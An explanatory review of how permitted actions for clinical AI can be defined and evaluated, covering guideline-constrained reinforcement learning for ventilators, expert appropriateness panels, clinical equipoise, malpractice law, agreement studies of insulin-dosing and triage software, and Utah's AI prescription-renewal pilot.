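*Guideline-informed reinforcement learning for mechanical ventilation in critical care* (den Hengst, Otten and colleagues, 2024) uses a guideline for ventilator settings as a filter on a learning program. The guideline comes from a trial in patients with severe lung inflammation, in which smaller breaths markedly reduced deaths. It starts patients on breaths of 6 ml of air per kilogram of predicted body weight and includes a table that pairs each oxygen level with suitable pressures.

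A hard limit enforces the two parts equally, but the evidence for them is unequal. The trial compared large breaths with small ones, and both groups used the same oxygen and pressure table. Its result therefore supports small breaths but doesn't show whether a different table would be better.

Turning the guideline into a limit also took judgement. In the doctoral thesis *Learning to Behave*, den Hengst (2023) explains that the researchers read the guideline as recommendations, not strict orders, and loosened some values after consulting clinicians. They raised the volume limit to 8.5 ml per kilogram, which increases it from 420 ml to 595 ml for a patient with a predicted weight of 70 kg. The guideline pairs 50% oxygen with a pressure of 8 or 10 units, while the loosened version allows anything from 4 to 10.

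The researchers divided each of the three settings into seven bands, which gives 343 combinations. Only 72 of these complied with the loosened guideline. These 72 were the same for every patient, although the method can also handle limits that depend on the patient's condition.

They tried two versions of the filter. One removed forbidden settings after the program had finished learning. If every setting the program might have chosen in some state was forbidden, it copied the clinicians instead, who did not always comply. The other version also removed forbidden settings when estimating the value of later steps, as BCQ does with its own limit, and it complied fully.

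The guideline also sets targets for patient measurements such as blood oxygen and blood acidity. These targets cannot be hard limits, because many patients are already outside them when treatment starts. The researchers instead gave the program extra reward for meeting the targets, and its estimated results generally got worse.

In a model of patient outcomes built from 10,581 periods of ventilation, the filtered program scored higher than the clinicians and only slightly lower than the unfiltered program. The recorded outcomes could barely be used to check this estimate, because the effective sample size was close to zero for programs that always chose the top-rated setting.

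The guideline and the spread of expert choices would have permitted different actions. In about 28,000 test decisions, clinicians chose one of the three highest volume bands 19% of the time, and the filtered program never did. They differed partly because hospitals were still adopting the recommendations when the data were collected. A limit based on how often clinicians chose each option would probably have preserved the older practice. But a guideline can also be wrong or out of date, and den Hengst notes that the best ventilator settings are still intensely debated.

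### Nine experts and a test for disagreement

Clinical trials often don't cover the many kinds of patients doctors see. In the 1980s, the research institute RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) developed a way to fill the gaps with expert judgement. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) describes the steps.

Researchers first review the evidence and write a list of narrowly defined types of patients. One entry describes a patient who has severe chest pain despite the best drug treatment, two diseased heart arteries, a weakened heart, a very positive stress test, and low to moderate surgical risk. Lists have ranged from about 200 entries to more than 3,000.

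A panel of typically nine experts then rates the treatment for each entry from 1 to 9. A 1 means the expected harms greatly outweigh the expected benefits, and a 9 means the opposite. A 5 means either that the harms and benefits are about equal or that the panellist cannot judge. Panellists ignore cost and imagine an average doctor in an average hospital.

Panellists first rate the entries at home, without contact with each other. Then they meet for a day or two, see how the whole panel voted, discuss the differences, and rate every entry again individually. The moderator does not push for consensus. The discussion is meant to remove differences that come from fatigue or misunderstanding. For example, if panellists find they are imagining different patients, they can split the entry in two. Researchers who work from hospital records cannot go back and do this.

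The final ratings put each entry into one of three classes:

- **Appropriate:** the median is 7 to 9, without disagreement.
- **Uncertain:** the median is 4 to 6, or there is disagreement, whatever the median.
- **Inappropriate:** the median is 1 to 3, without disagreement.

For a panel of nine, "disagreement" usually means that at least three ratings fall between 1 and 3 and at least three fall between 7 and 9.

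Suppose the nine ratings are 2, 3, 3, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9. The median is 7, so the treatment would normally count as appropriate. But three panellists gave low ratings and six gave high ones, so the treatment counts as uncertain. If one of the 3s had been a 4, it would count as appropriate.

Other definitions of disagreement have been used. One requires only a single rating in each of the two extreme ranges, so both versions of this panel would count as disagreeing. Another requires at least one 1 and at least one 9, and neither version meets it.

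Here, strong disagreement among experts takes permission away from an agent if the designer permits only appropriate treatments, whereas with a KL budget, disagreement gives the agent more freedom. Fitch and colleagues don't treat "uncertain" as a prohibition, however, and suggest that such results can show where a randomised trial would be most valuable.

The method also separates what a doctor may do from what a doctor must do. In an optional third round, panellists rate whether an appropriate treatment is *necessary*, which means, among other things, that failing to offer it would be improper care. An agent that can choose to do nothing could withhold every treatment on a list of appropriate ones, and a list of necessary treatments would prevent that.

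Early studies using the method found that how often doctors perform a procedure is a poor guide to whether experts approve of it. Regions with many procedures generally did not have a larger share of inappropriate ones, though RAND's researchers had suspected they would. Doctors in Britain performed a seventh as many heart procedures as those in the United States, yet one study found that many British patients who needed a procedure went without while others had one they didn't need.

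The answer can also depend on who sits on the panel, particularly where evidence is weak. Fitch and colleagues cite a study in which three panels rating hysterectomy agreed with each other less than three panels rating procedures to restore blood flow to the heart, for which the evidence was much stronger. The test also doesn't detect shared errors, since nine panellists with the same mistaken belief might all give the treatment an 8.

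### When disagreement permits random assignment

In a randomised trial, chance determines which treatment each patient gets. But doctors have a duty to offer the best treatment they know of, so a trial seems to require that they not know which treatment is better. Researchers call this uncertainty *equipoise*.

Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, argued that the usual understanding of the requirement made most trials impossible. Under that understanding, the evidence for the two treatments had to be exactly balanced, a state he called theoretical equipoise, which a few early results or even a hunch would upset. He cited a breast cancer trial that ended for lack of patients, largely because the doctors who were supposed to enrol them already preferred one treatment.

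Freedman's alternative, *clinical equipoise*, is based on uncertainty within the profession instead of in one doctor's mind. A trial is ethical if expert clinicians honestly disagree about which treatment is better, or soon will because of new evidence, and the trial is designed so that its result can be expected to settle the dispute. A doctor who strongly prefers treatment B may still take part, as long as they recognise that responsible colleagues prefer A. Freedman thought the doctor might have to tell patients about this preference.

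He reasoned that good medicine rests on evidence that convinces the profession, not on individual guesses. A patient whose doctor prefers B could just as easily have seen an equally competent doctor who prefers A, so random assignment does not deny the patient a treatment the profession knows to be better.

Critics of Freedman's version of equipoise consider it too permissive. Under the rival view, which *Rehabilitating equipoise* (2003) traces to Charles Fried, a physician may offer a trial only when personally uncertain. The SUPPORT trial of oxygen levels in premature infants later drew wide attention to the ethics of randomising within accepted practice.

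The nine ratings in the example above would probably satisfy Freedman's first condition. The same disagreement that keeps a treatment from being labeled "appropriate" can therefore make it ethical to give that treatment to half the patients in a trial. The two rules are compatible if a designer separates routine care from research. An agent in routine care would avoid the disputed treatment or ask a doctor, while a trial could assign it at random with patients' consent.

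Clinical equipoise does not justify an agent giving everyone its favourite of the disputed treatments, because that would leave no comparison group to settle the dispute. The trial it permits must also stop once the results are so strong that no open-minded clinician would still favour the losing treatment.

Equipoise is of limited help when all experts share an error. Freedman considers a trial unethical if no expert supports the treatment, as with Laetrile, a discredited cancer remedy. By the same reasoning, a good treatment that every expert wrongly rejects could not be tested in a trial until new evidence had persuaded some experts, or was about to. An analysis of patient records might provide that evidence, even if the analysis is too weak to justify changing routine care.

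### Following other experts as a legal defence

English law gives doctors wide protection when experts disagree. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy because his doctor had not given him a muscle relaxant. Some doctors used relaxants routinely, while others thought they added risk. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper, even if other doctors would do something else, and the jury found for the hospital.

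That body of doctors can be small. In *De Freitas v O'Brien* (1995), the Court of Appeal accepted the practice of about 11 spinal specialists in a country with more than 1,000 orthopaedic surgeons and neurosurgeons. A rule requiring support from 5% of surgeons would have excluded the practice.

In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords added that a judge may reject expert opinion that cannot withstand logical analysis, for example because the experts never properly weighed the risks against the benefits. The Lords expected such rejections to be rare. They accepted the defence experts' opinion in this case, and the injured child's family lost.

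In two American cases, courts went further and faulted the common practice of a whole trade or profession. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm. With working radio receivers, the crews would have heard a weather warning, but most tug owners did not supply radios. The court still held the owners of the two tugs liable, reasoning that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

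*Helling v. Carey* (1974) applied similar reasoning to medicine. A woman lost much of her sight to glaucoma, in which high pressure can damage the eye. Her eye doctors had not tested her for it until she was 32. Experts on both sides agreed that the profession did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about 1 in 25,000 of them had the disease. Washington State's Supreme Court still found the doctors negligent, because the test was cheap and harmless.

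*Helling* is the clearest example of a court rejecting a practice on which the experts agreed, and it also shows the risk of doing so. Finding one case of glaucoma would mean testing about 25,000 people, some of whom would get false alarms, and judges are not obviously better than eye doctors at deciding whether that is worthwhile. Few other courts have followed the decision.

American malpractice law has traditionally relied on custom, meaning what physicians usually do, but that is changing. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, announced a new restatement, or summary, of malpractice law in *Torts: Medical Malpractice Is Approved* (2024). Restatements do not bind courts but often influence them. Peters writes in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (2024) that earlier restatements let physicians' customary practice set the legal standard.

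The new restatement defines reasonable care as the "care, skill, and knowledge regarded as competent among similar medical providers" (quoted in Healthcare Perspectives Blog, *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability*, 2025). This moves the standard from what doctors do to what they judge competent. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (Aaron, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) adds that juries can sometimes override custom that falls short of contemporary standards. The restatement also gives evidence-based guidelines a role but leaves open how courts should handle guidelines of uneven quality.

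### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

Some legal scholars have worried that malpractice law will discourage doctors from following AI advice that departs from standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* with a representative sample of American adults, of whom 1,356 remained after exclusions.

Each participant read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An approved AI system that the hospital used routinely recommended either the standard 900 mg of a chemotherapy drug or a nonstandard 4,500 mg. The doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision.

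In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The table gives the average ratings. Higher ratings mean the doctor seemed more reasonable.

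| Dose given | Dose the AI recommended | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

In the first experiment, agreeing with the AI raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose the doctor gave, while giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68. The AI's advice therefore affected ratings more than standard practice did, even though the nonstandard dose was five times as large as the standard one. The effects were smaller in the American repeat. Among German adults, the AI's support made little difference to the rating of the nonstandard dose.

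In every group of the repeat study, doctors who rejected nonstandard advice got about the same rating as those who followed it, so giving the usual treatment did not clearly protect them once an AI had recommended something else. Similarly, AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet, reported that people see radiologists who miss a finding as more liable after contradicting an AI than after working without one.

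Real jurors would hear expert witnesses from both sides, but these participants heard none. They also read that the system was approved and in routine use, which may have made its advice seem like accepted practice. Still, the results show a risk in building a permitted set from people's judgements of what is reasonable. If the people judging know what the AI recommends, the recommendation itself can make an unusual action look acceptable. A panel should therefore rate the actions before it sees the AI's choice.

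### The five doses under each rule

Most of these rules require more information than the number of clinicians who choose each vasopressor dose. So suppose that a guideline recommends giving this patient a vasopressor, up to the high dose, and that nine panellists rate the options as follows.

| Dose | Clinicians who choose it | Panel ratings | Median | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 2, 3, 3, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 | 7 | Uncertain |
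| Low | 28 | 5, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 7 | Appropriate |
| Medium | 16 | 3, 5, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 | 7 | Appropriate |
| High | 5 | 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 7, 7, 8 | 4 | Uncertain |
| Very high | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 5 | 2 | Inappropriate |

The next table shows what each rule would probably permit. The legal entries are rough because a court would consider the reasons behind a choice as well as who supports it.

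| Rule | None | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline as a hard limit | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| RAND/UCLA, appropriate only | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Clinical equipoise | In a trial | In a trial | In a trial | Perhaps in a trial | No |
| *Bolam* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably not |
| *Bolitho* | If the reasons hold up | If the reasons hold up | If the reasons hold up | If the reasons hold up | Probably not |
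| 2024 restatement | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Disputed | No |
| *T.J. Hooper* and *Helling* | If the court finds it reasonable | If the court finds it reasonable | If the court finds it reasonable | If the court finds it reasonable | If the court finds it reasonable |

The rules conflict most clearly over withholding vasopressors. Half the clinicians choose this, and *Bolam* would protect them, but the guideline forbids it. The panel calls it uncertain, even though five of its nine members rate it 7 or higher.

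If the best treatment is a drug that none of the 100 clinicians uses, only a court following the reasoning in *T.J. Hooper* and *Helling* could find them all at fault for not using it. A guideline could also recommend the drug, but only if its writers knew something the clinicians did not.

The rules also differ in how often they would let an agent use a disputed dose. *Bolam* sets no limit, because courts usually examine one decision at a time, after it has harmed someone. A trial that compared no vasopressor, the low dose and the high dose in equal groups would give the high dose to about 33 of every 100 patients, and would show whether that dose was better.

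## Studies that compare an algorithm with the disagreement among doctors

Courts and expert panels usually judge one choice or one treatment at a time. To judge an algorithm as a whole, researchers often give the same cases to the algorithm and to several doctors. The algorithm passes if it agrees with the doctors about as often as they agree with one another.

The test suits decisions with no known correct answer. If two good doctors choose the same action only half the time, it is unreasonable to require an algorithm to match each of them 90% of the time.

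In the five-dose example, two clinicians picked at random chose the same vasopressor dose about 35% of the time. An algorithm that always gives no vasopressor matches 50% of the clinicians, so it passes easily. One that always gives the low dose matches 28%, and one that always gives the medium dose matches 16%. Both fail unless the researchers allow a generous margin, even though the rule requiring five users permits both doses. The test therefore favours the most common choice. It also assesses the algorithm as a whole, so passing it does not limit what the algorithm may do for the next patient.

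### Twenty-six physicians and fifteen insulin pumps

An insulin pump for type 1 diabetes has three main settings. The *basal rate* is the background flow of insulin, the *carbohydrate ratio* determines how much extra the patient gets for a meal, and the *correction factor* determines how much extra they get to lower high blood sugar. Each setting can change from hour to hour.

In *Adjusting insulin doses in patients with type 1 diabetes* (Nimri, Dassau and colleagues, 2018), 26 physicians from 16 centres reviewed three weeks of pump and blood-sugar data on each of 15 patients and wrote down how they would change the settings. Advisor Pro, a program made by DreaMed Diabetes, did the same.

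The researchers compared the recommendations hour by hour, which gave 1,080 comparison points (15 patients, 24 hours and three settings). At each point, a recommendation could raise the insulin dose, lower it or leave it unchanged. Two recommendations fully agreed if they went in the same direction and fully disagreed if they went in opposite directions. In the remaining comparisons, one recommendation changed the dose and the other did not.

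| Setting | Full agreement, two physicians | Full agreement, program and physician | Full disagreement, two physicians | Full disagreement, program and physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basal rate | 41% | 41.5% | 12% | 10% |
| Carbohydrate ratio | 45% | 48% | 9.5% | 3.5% |
| Correction factor | 45.5% | 43.5% | 10% | 8.5% |

These figures come from the paper's table. Its text attributes the 3.5% to the correction factor instead.

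Senior physicians agreed with one another no more than trainees did, so inexperience does not explain the disagreement. Even physicians at the same centre agreed only about half the time.

The researchers used a non-inferiority test: they tested whether the program was worse than the physicians by more than a set margin. They took the margins from the physicians' results. The program's average agreement with a physician had to be significantly above the 25th percentile of agreement between pairs of physicians, a level that three-quarters of the pairs exceeded. Its average disagreement had to be significantly below the 75th percentile of disagreement between pairs. The program passed both tests for all three settings.

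The paper reports 351 pairs of physicians, but 26 physicians form only 325 pairs. The 26 extra pairs match the number of comparisons between the program and a physician. If the researchers included those by mistake, they partly compared the program with itself.

### Wide disagreement makes the test easier

Pairs of physicians agreed on the basal rate 41% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. If these agreement rates follow a bell curve, the 25th percentile is about 35%. If another group of doctors agreed 90% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points, its 25th percentile would be about 87%. With the 25th percentile as the threshold, an algorithm that matches the insulin physicians 40% of the time passes, while one that matches the second group 80% of the time fails.

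Disagreement lowers the pass mark by reducing average agreement. If some pairs agree much less than others, the pass mark drops even more, because the 25th percentile falls further below the average.

A program that never changed the basal rate might even pass, though it would leave any badly set pump as it was. In 47% of the comparisons between physicians, exactly one of the two left the basal rate alone. This is possible only if the physicians left it alone at least about a third of the time. The program would therefore match them at least that often, which is close to the pass mark or above it. It would also have no full disagreements, because it never raises or lowers the rate.

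The averages also mix easy cases with disputed ones. For one patient, 92% of the physicians recommended lowering the correction factor, and so did Advisor Pro. An algorithm that disagreed in such a case would worry most doctors, but a single case barely affects the average. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, discuss AI systems that grade other AI systems. They recommend reporting results separately for cases where clinicians agreed and cases where they split, which would help here too.

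The study gives some evidence that the program was cautious. It made small dose changes, while a few physicians proposed very large ones, including increases of up to 150%. Caution matters because too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar, but small changes can also leave a patient with too little insulin for longer.

Nimri and colleagues did not examine whether the doctors' or the algorithm's recommendations would have improved the patients' blood sugar. They left that to a randomised trial, ADVICE4U. Several of the researchers, including Nimri, owned shares in DreaMed.

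A follow-up, *Comparison of Insulin Dose Adjustments Made by Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support Systems* (2022), covered patients who inject insulin several times a day instead of using a pump. Twenty physicians and a program called Endo.Digital adjusted doses for 17 patients. The program again passed the non-inferiority tests on the direction of change, and its changes were consistently smaller than the physicians'. This makes the first result less likely to be due to chance, but the follow-up has the same weakness because it also used the physicians' disagreement as the benchmark.

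US regulators did not treat Advisor Pro as a replacement for a physician. In *Classification of the Insulin Therapy Adjustment Device* (2018), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created a category for this type of device and attached conditions to it. One excludes devices intended for automated insulin dosing, so a person has to decide whether to act on the advice. Another requires robust data showing that the recommendations are clinically valid. The order does not require a specific level of agreement with physicians.

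### Tests for adding a model to a panel

*How to Evaluate Medical AI* (Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues, 2025) turns the idea into a general formula for deciding whether a model belongs among the experts. Seven resident physicians read 360 conversations between a patient and a doctor, who in some cases was played by a language model. The physicians and several language models each listed three possible diagnoses per conversation. Two lists matched if they shared at least one diagnosis.

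Their lenient score is

the model's highest agreement with any one expert ÷ the lowest agreement between any two experts.

A score above 1 is a pass. The paper interprets a pass as meaning that the model differs less from the average expert than the most deviant expert does. The formula is easier to satisfy than this interpretation implies, because it counts only the expert whom the model matches best.

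Suppose six doctors match one another in 90% of cases, while a seventh matches each of them in only 30%. A model that matches the seventh doctor in 35% of cases and each of the others in 20% scores 35 ÷ 30, or about 1.17. It passes because one unusual doctor sets the standard for the whole panel.

A stricter score divides the model's average agreement with the experts by the experts' average agreement with one another. In the same example, that is about 22% divided by 73%, or 0.3, so the model fails. Kopanichuk and colleagues let the user choose any blend of the two scores. Two of the models they tested failed even on the lenient score for three diagnoses. The best models, including DeepSeek-V3, agreed with the physicians at least about as much as the physicians agreed with one another.

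In half of the conversations, the person playing the patient followed a script and knew which disease the patient was supposed to have. Those conversations therefore had a correct answer, but the scores compare the models only with the seven physicians.

### A triage agent that found more emergencies

Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026), in *From Days to Minutes*, tested an agent that does more than match a panel. AnsibleHealth, a company that monitors chronically ill patients at home, built the agent, called Sentinel, on the language model Claude Opus 4.6. It looks up a patient's records and sorts each new reading of blood pressure, blood oxygen or weight into one of four levels:

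- **Emergency:** contact the patient within 60 minutes.
- **Urgent:** contact the patient within 24 hours.
- **Monitor:** review within 14 days.
- **Not an issue:** do nothing.

Three physicians and three nurse practitioners graded 500 past readings from 340 patients, with three reviewers for each reading. Two reviewers chose the same level 59.7% of the time on average. The agent matched a reviewer 62.1% of the time, so it passes the usual test of agreeing with reviewers as often as they agree with each other.

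The reviewers used the levels very differently. One labeled 0.8% of readings as emergencies and another labeled 16%. When reviewers graded 20 of their readings again, they chose the same level as before only 76% of the time on average.

The study reports that the agent detected 97.5% of emergencies, while the reviewers detected 60%. To calculate this, the researchers left out each of the three reviewers in turn. If the other two had given a reading the same level, the researchers treated that level as the right answer and scored both the omitted reviewer and the agent against it. The agent and the reviewers were therefore judged by the same standard, but an "emergency" was any reading that two reviewers called one, whether or not the patient became seriously ill.

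In 40 such comparisons, the agent chose "emergency" 39 times and the omitted reviewers chose it 24 times. A reading that all three reviewers called an emergency counts three times, so the comparisons cover fewer than 40 readings. The analysis also excludes every reading on which the other two reviewers disagreed. These make up between 36% and 46% of each reviewer's readings and may well be the hardest ones.

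Part of the gap comes from how often each rater used the emergency label, since a rater who uses it often will catch more of the readings that other people call emergencies. The agent called 12.6% of all readings emergencies. Among the 467 readings with a majority verdict, the reviewers' majority called 5.1% emergencies and agreed with only 23 of the agent's 56 emergency labels.

One nurse practitioner's results show how much the label matters. This reviewer detected only 1 of 8 emergencies but flagged 20 of the 21 readings that two colleagues thought needed action within a day. The reviewer probably graded most of the emergencies as urgent rather than overlooking them.

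The reviewers also worked quickly, with median times ranging from 7 to 28 seconds per reading, although they had no time limit. They saw a prepared summary, while the agent searched the records itself. In the study, the agent was more likely than a quick human reviewer to raise an alarm that two other quick reviewers would raise. This could be valuable in a monitoring service, where a missed alarm may be worse than a false one, but it doesn't show that the agent recognises illness better than doctors do.

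Two physicians regraded 17 readings that the agent had placed at least two levels above the reviewers' majority. Each chose a higher level than the majority had in at least 15 of them, and after discussion they did so in all 17. However, they could read the agent's full reasoning before they decided. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend hiding an AI system's verdict from auditors, and cite a study in which wrong AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists reading mammograms. The two physicians also did not grade the 38 readings that the agent had placed below the majority, where a mistake could have been more dangerous.

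All six reviewers were authors of the paper, and AnsibleHealth paid for the study. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they measured agreement and reliability, not clinical outcomes.

### One answer where physicians split

An algorithm can agree with doctors more often than they agree with one another without having better judgement. Suppose 25 doctors split 18 to 7 over a case. Two doctors picked at random agree 58% of the time. A program that always gives the majority's answer agrees with a randomly picked doctor 72% of the time, because it never gives the minority's answer.

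This kind of consistency is common in language models. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 medical dilemmas, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will, each with two reasonable options. They put the dilemmas to 25 US physicians once and to 12 language models ten times each.

The physicians were often divided, with no more than 70% choosing the same option in 24 of the 50 cases. A typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases, and it was no less consistent when the physicians were split. The models' responses usually included considerations on both sides before stating a choice.

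The researchers then estimated how much weight each model and each physician gave to four values: the patient's own wishes, the patient's benefit, avoiding harm, and fairness. They measured how far each model was from the physicians' pooled weights. Eight of the 12 models were no further away than 95% of individual physicians were. The other four gave the patient's wishes a weight of 6% to 13%, compared with 44% in the physicians' pooled weights.

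Eight of the models therefore look like individual physicians with ordinary opinions. But a physician with unusual priorities affects only their own patients, who can get a second opinion. If a hospital system uses one model everywhere, every patient gets the same priorities. Comparing the model with one physician at a time does not detect this. Researchers would have to compare the whole distribution of the model's answers with that of the physicians' answers.

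Copying the distribution would not always be better, though. If the physicians split because some of them made a mistake, a model that reproduced the split would reproduce the mistake. Chandak and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing dilemmas in which both options were defensible, but that can't be assumed for most medical decisions.

### Why agreement cannot detect a shared error

In the five-dose example, neither the counts alone nor an agreement test can show whether the clinicians gave too little vasopressor or too much. The test uses only the algorithm's and the clinicians' choices, so an algorithm that always withholds the drug passes and one that always gives the medium dose fails, regardless of which is right for the patients.

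More detailed reporting can reveal rare errors, but not errors that the clinicians share. Abou Mrad and colleagues give an example in which clinicians find 5 of 100 AI-written notes unsafe. An AI grader passes all five and wrongly rejects five safe ones, so it agrees with the clinicians on 90% of the notes but detects none of the unsafe ones. A table of the grader's mistakes would show this. If the clinicians had also missed the danger, the table would count the grader's decisions to pass those five notes as correct.

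Hospitals often review only the cases in which an AI system and a doctor disagree. Abou Mrad and colleagues advise also reviewing a random sample of the cases in which they agree, because the AI and the doctor may have made the same error. This helps if the doctor was hurried or lacked information, but much less if the reviewer learned the same mistaken rule. In that case, only patients' outcomes or new evidence can reveal the error.

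### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic handles prescription renewals. State and federal laws don't allow this, but Utah officials waived the requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

The system may renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs that treat long-term conditions, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. In a memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) said that the list excludes controlled substances, injected drugs, short courses of antibiotics, and drugs that need routine laboratory tests. The system may not start a new treatment or change an existing one. It must pass complicated cases to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any time.

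The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out three phases:

1. A physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. A physician checks each renewal soon after the system issues it.
3. Physicians check only a random sample.

Doctronic's system must prove consistently safe in one phase before the next begins. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires the company to report monthly how often physicians agree with the system's approvals and with its refusals. These rates are therefore part of the evidence for removing physicians from individual decisions.

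In a separate Utah pilot with a company called Legion, the Utah Department of Commerce requires agreement above 98% on the first 250 requests and above 99% on the next 1,000. These thresholds are much higher than the 40% to 60% agreement in the insulin and triage studies, as they should be if renewals are routine. But if one renewal in 1,000 would cause serious harm, there is a 78% chance that the first 250 requests include no such case.

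Doctronic's first results cover five months. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. Escalating the difficult cases is sensible, but it makes high agreement on the rest easier to reach. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians.

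After about three months, the state's page on the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic analysed the cases in which its system and the physicians disagreed, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the state judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

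A review of disagreements would miss an error that the system and the physician both made. Suppose a patient's kidney function has declined since the last prescription, and neither the system nor the physician has the test result that shows it. Both approve the renewal, so the case is recorded in the pilot as an agreement. The company must also send excerpts from a random sample of cases to the state. Independent doctors could find such errors if they read the excerpts alongside the patients' full records.

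The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. In its letter of 20 April, which 11 of the 14 members signed, the board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every refill requires a fresh assessment, and that without one, patients can stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. It said that the pilot met the standard of care because a physician was already reviewing every renewal, and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. It invited the board to help review the agreement rates. The reply is a reasonable defence of the first phase, but the board's objection applies more strongly to the third, when most renewals would have no physician review.

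The American College of Physicians argued in a joint letter that agreement rates alone do not establish that the system is safe to use independently. It pointed out that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. TechTarget reported that Michelle Mello of Stanford was concerned that the contract is unclear about Doctronic's accountability if a prescribing error injures someone.

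Physicians can approve nearly all of a system's individual decisions and still not want it to act alone. For *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 136 US clinicians who prescribe drugs. Only 23.5% supported letting AI refill low-risk drugs without a clinician's approval for patients with straightforward conditions, and 14% for patients with complex ones. The clinicians came from email lists at several institutions, so they may not be typical.

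A record of dispensed drugs does not include recent test results or new diagnoses, which the May memorandum concedes matter most for the long-term conditions in the pilot. But the memorandum argues that ordinary practice is often no better informed. Covering doctors approve refill requests with little individual review, and pharmacists in most states may extend a prescription based on dispensing records alone when they cannot reach the prescriber.

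This is a fair argument against holding the AI system to a standard that few clinics meet. But if ordinary refills get little review, matching ordinary practice is weak evidence that the system is safe. The state recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their health records or accept a free telehealth appointment, but made neither compulsory.

The memorandum also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the drug list and requiring screening questions about bleeding before each refill of certain blood thinners. Patients taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. These proposals followed advice from clinical experts and public criticism from members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards. The critics looked for ways a renewal could hurt a patient, which agreement rates do not measure.

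The pilot's five-month results appeared in May 2026, and the pilot was still in its first phase when Fierce Healthcare reported on them. The agreement lasts 12 months, so it should end around January 2027 unless the state extends it. Either side can end it sooner for any reason.

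## Randomized trials and experiments with clinicians

Researchers measured patient outcomes with Advisor Pro, the insulin program from the previous section, in a randomised trial called ADVICE4U. Agreement studies do not measure these outcomes.

### Two trials of insulin dosing

*Insulin dose optimization using an automated artificial intelligence-based decision support system* (Nimri, Battelino and colleagues, 2020) reports ADVICE4U, a trial that randomly assigned 108 people aged 10 to 21 with type 1 diabetes to two equal groups. Every three weeks for six months, the decision support system, Advisor Pro, adjusted patients' insulin pump settings in one group, and physicians at specialist centres adjusted them in the other.

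The main measure was the share of time that blood sugar stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL. According to Healio's *AI-based decision support tool optimizes insulin use for youths* (2020), that share was 50.2% with the software and 51.6% with the physicians, a difference of about 20 minutes a day. Dangerously low readings, below 54 mg/dL, made up 1.3% of the total with the software and 1.0% with the physicians. The software passed the non-inferiority test on both measures.

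The physician group had three severe events (two episodes of very low blood sugar and one of ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), and the software group had none. This is weak evidence that the software was safer, because if both groups faced the same risk, all three events would still fall in the same group about a quarter of the time.

The trial organisers' announcement, *Nature Medicine publishes results reporting equal clinical outcome* (NextDREAM Consortium, 2020), also reports that HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the previous few months, fell significantly in the software group (by 0.32 percentage points) but not in the physician group (by 0.19 points). The 95% confidence intervals for the two falls overlap heavily, so the figures do not show that the software did better. Funding for the trial passed through DreaMed Diabetes, the software's maker.

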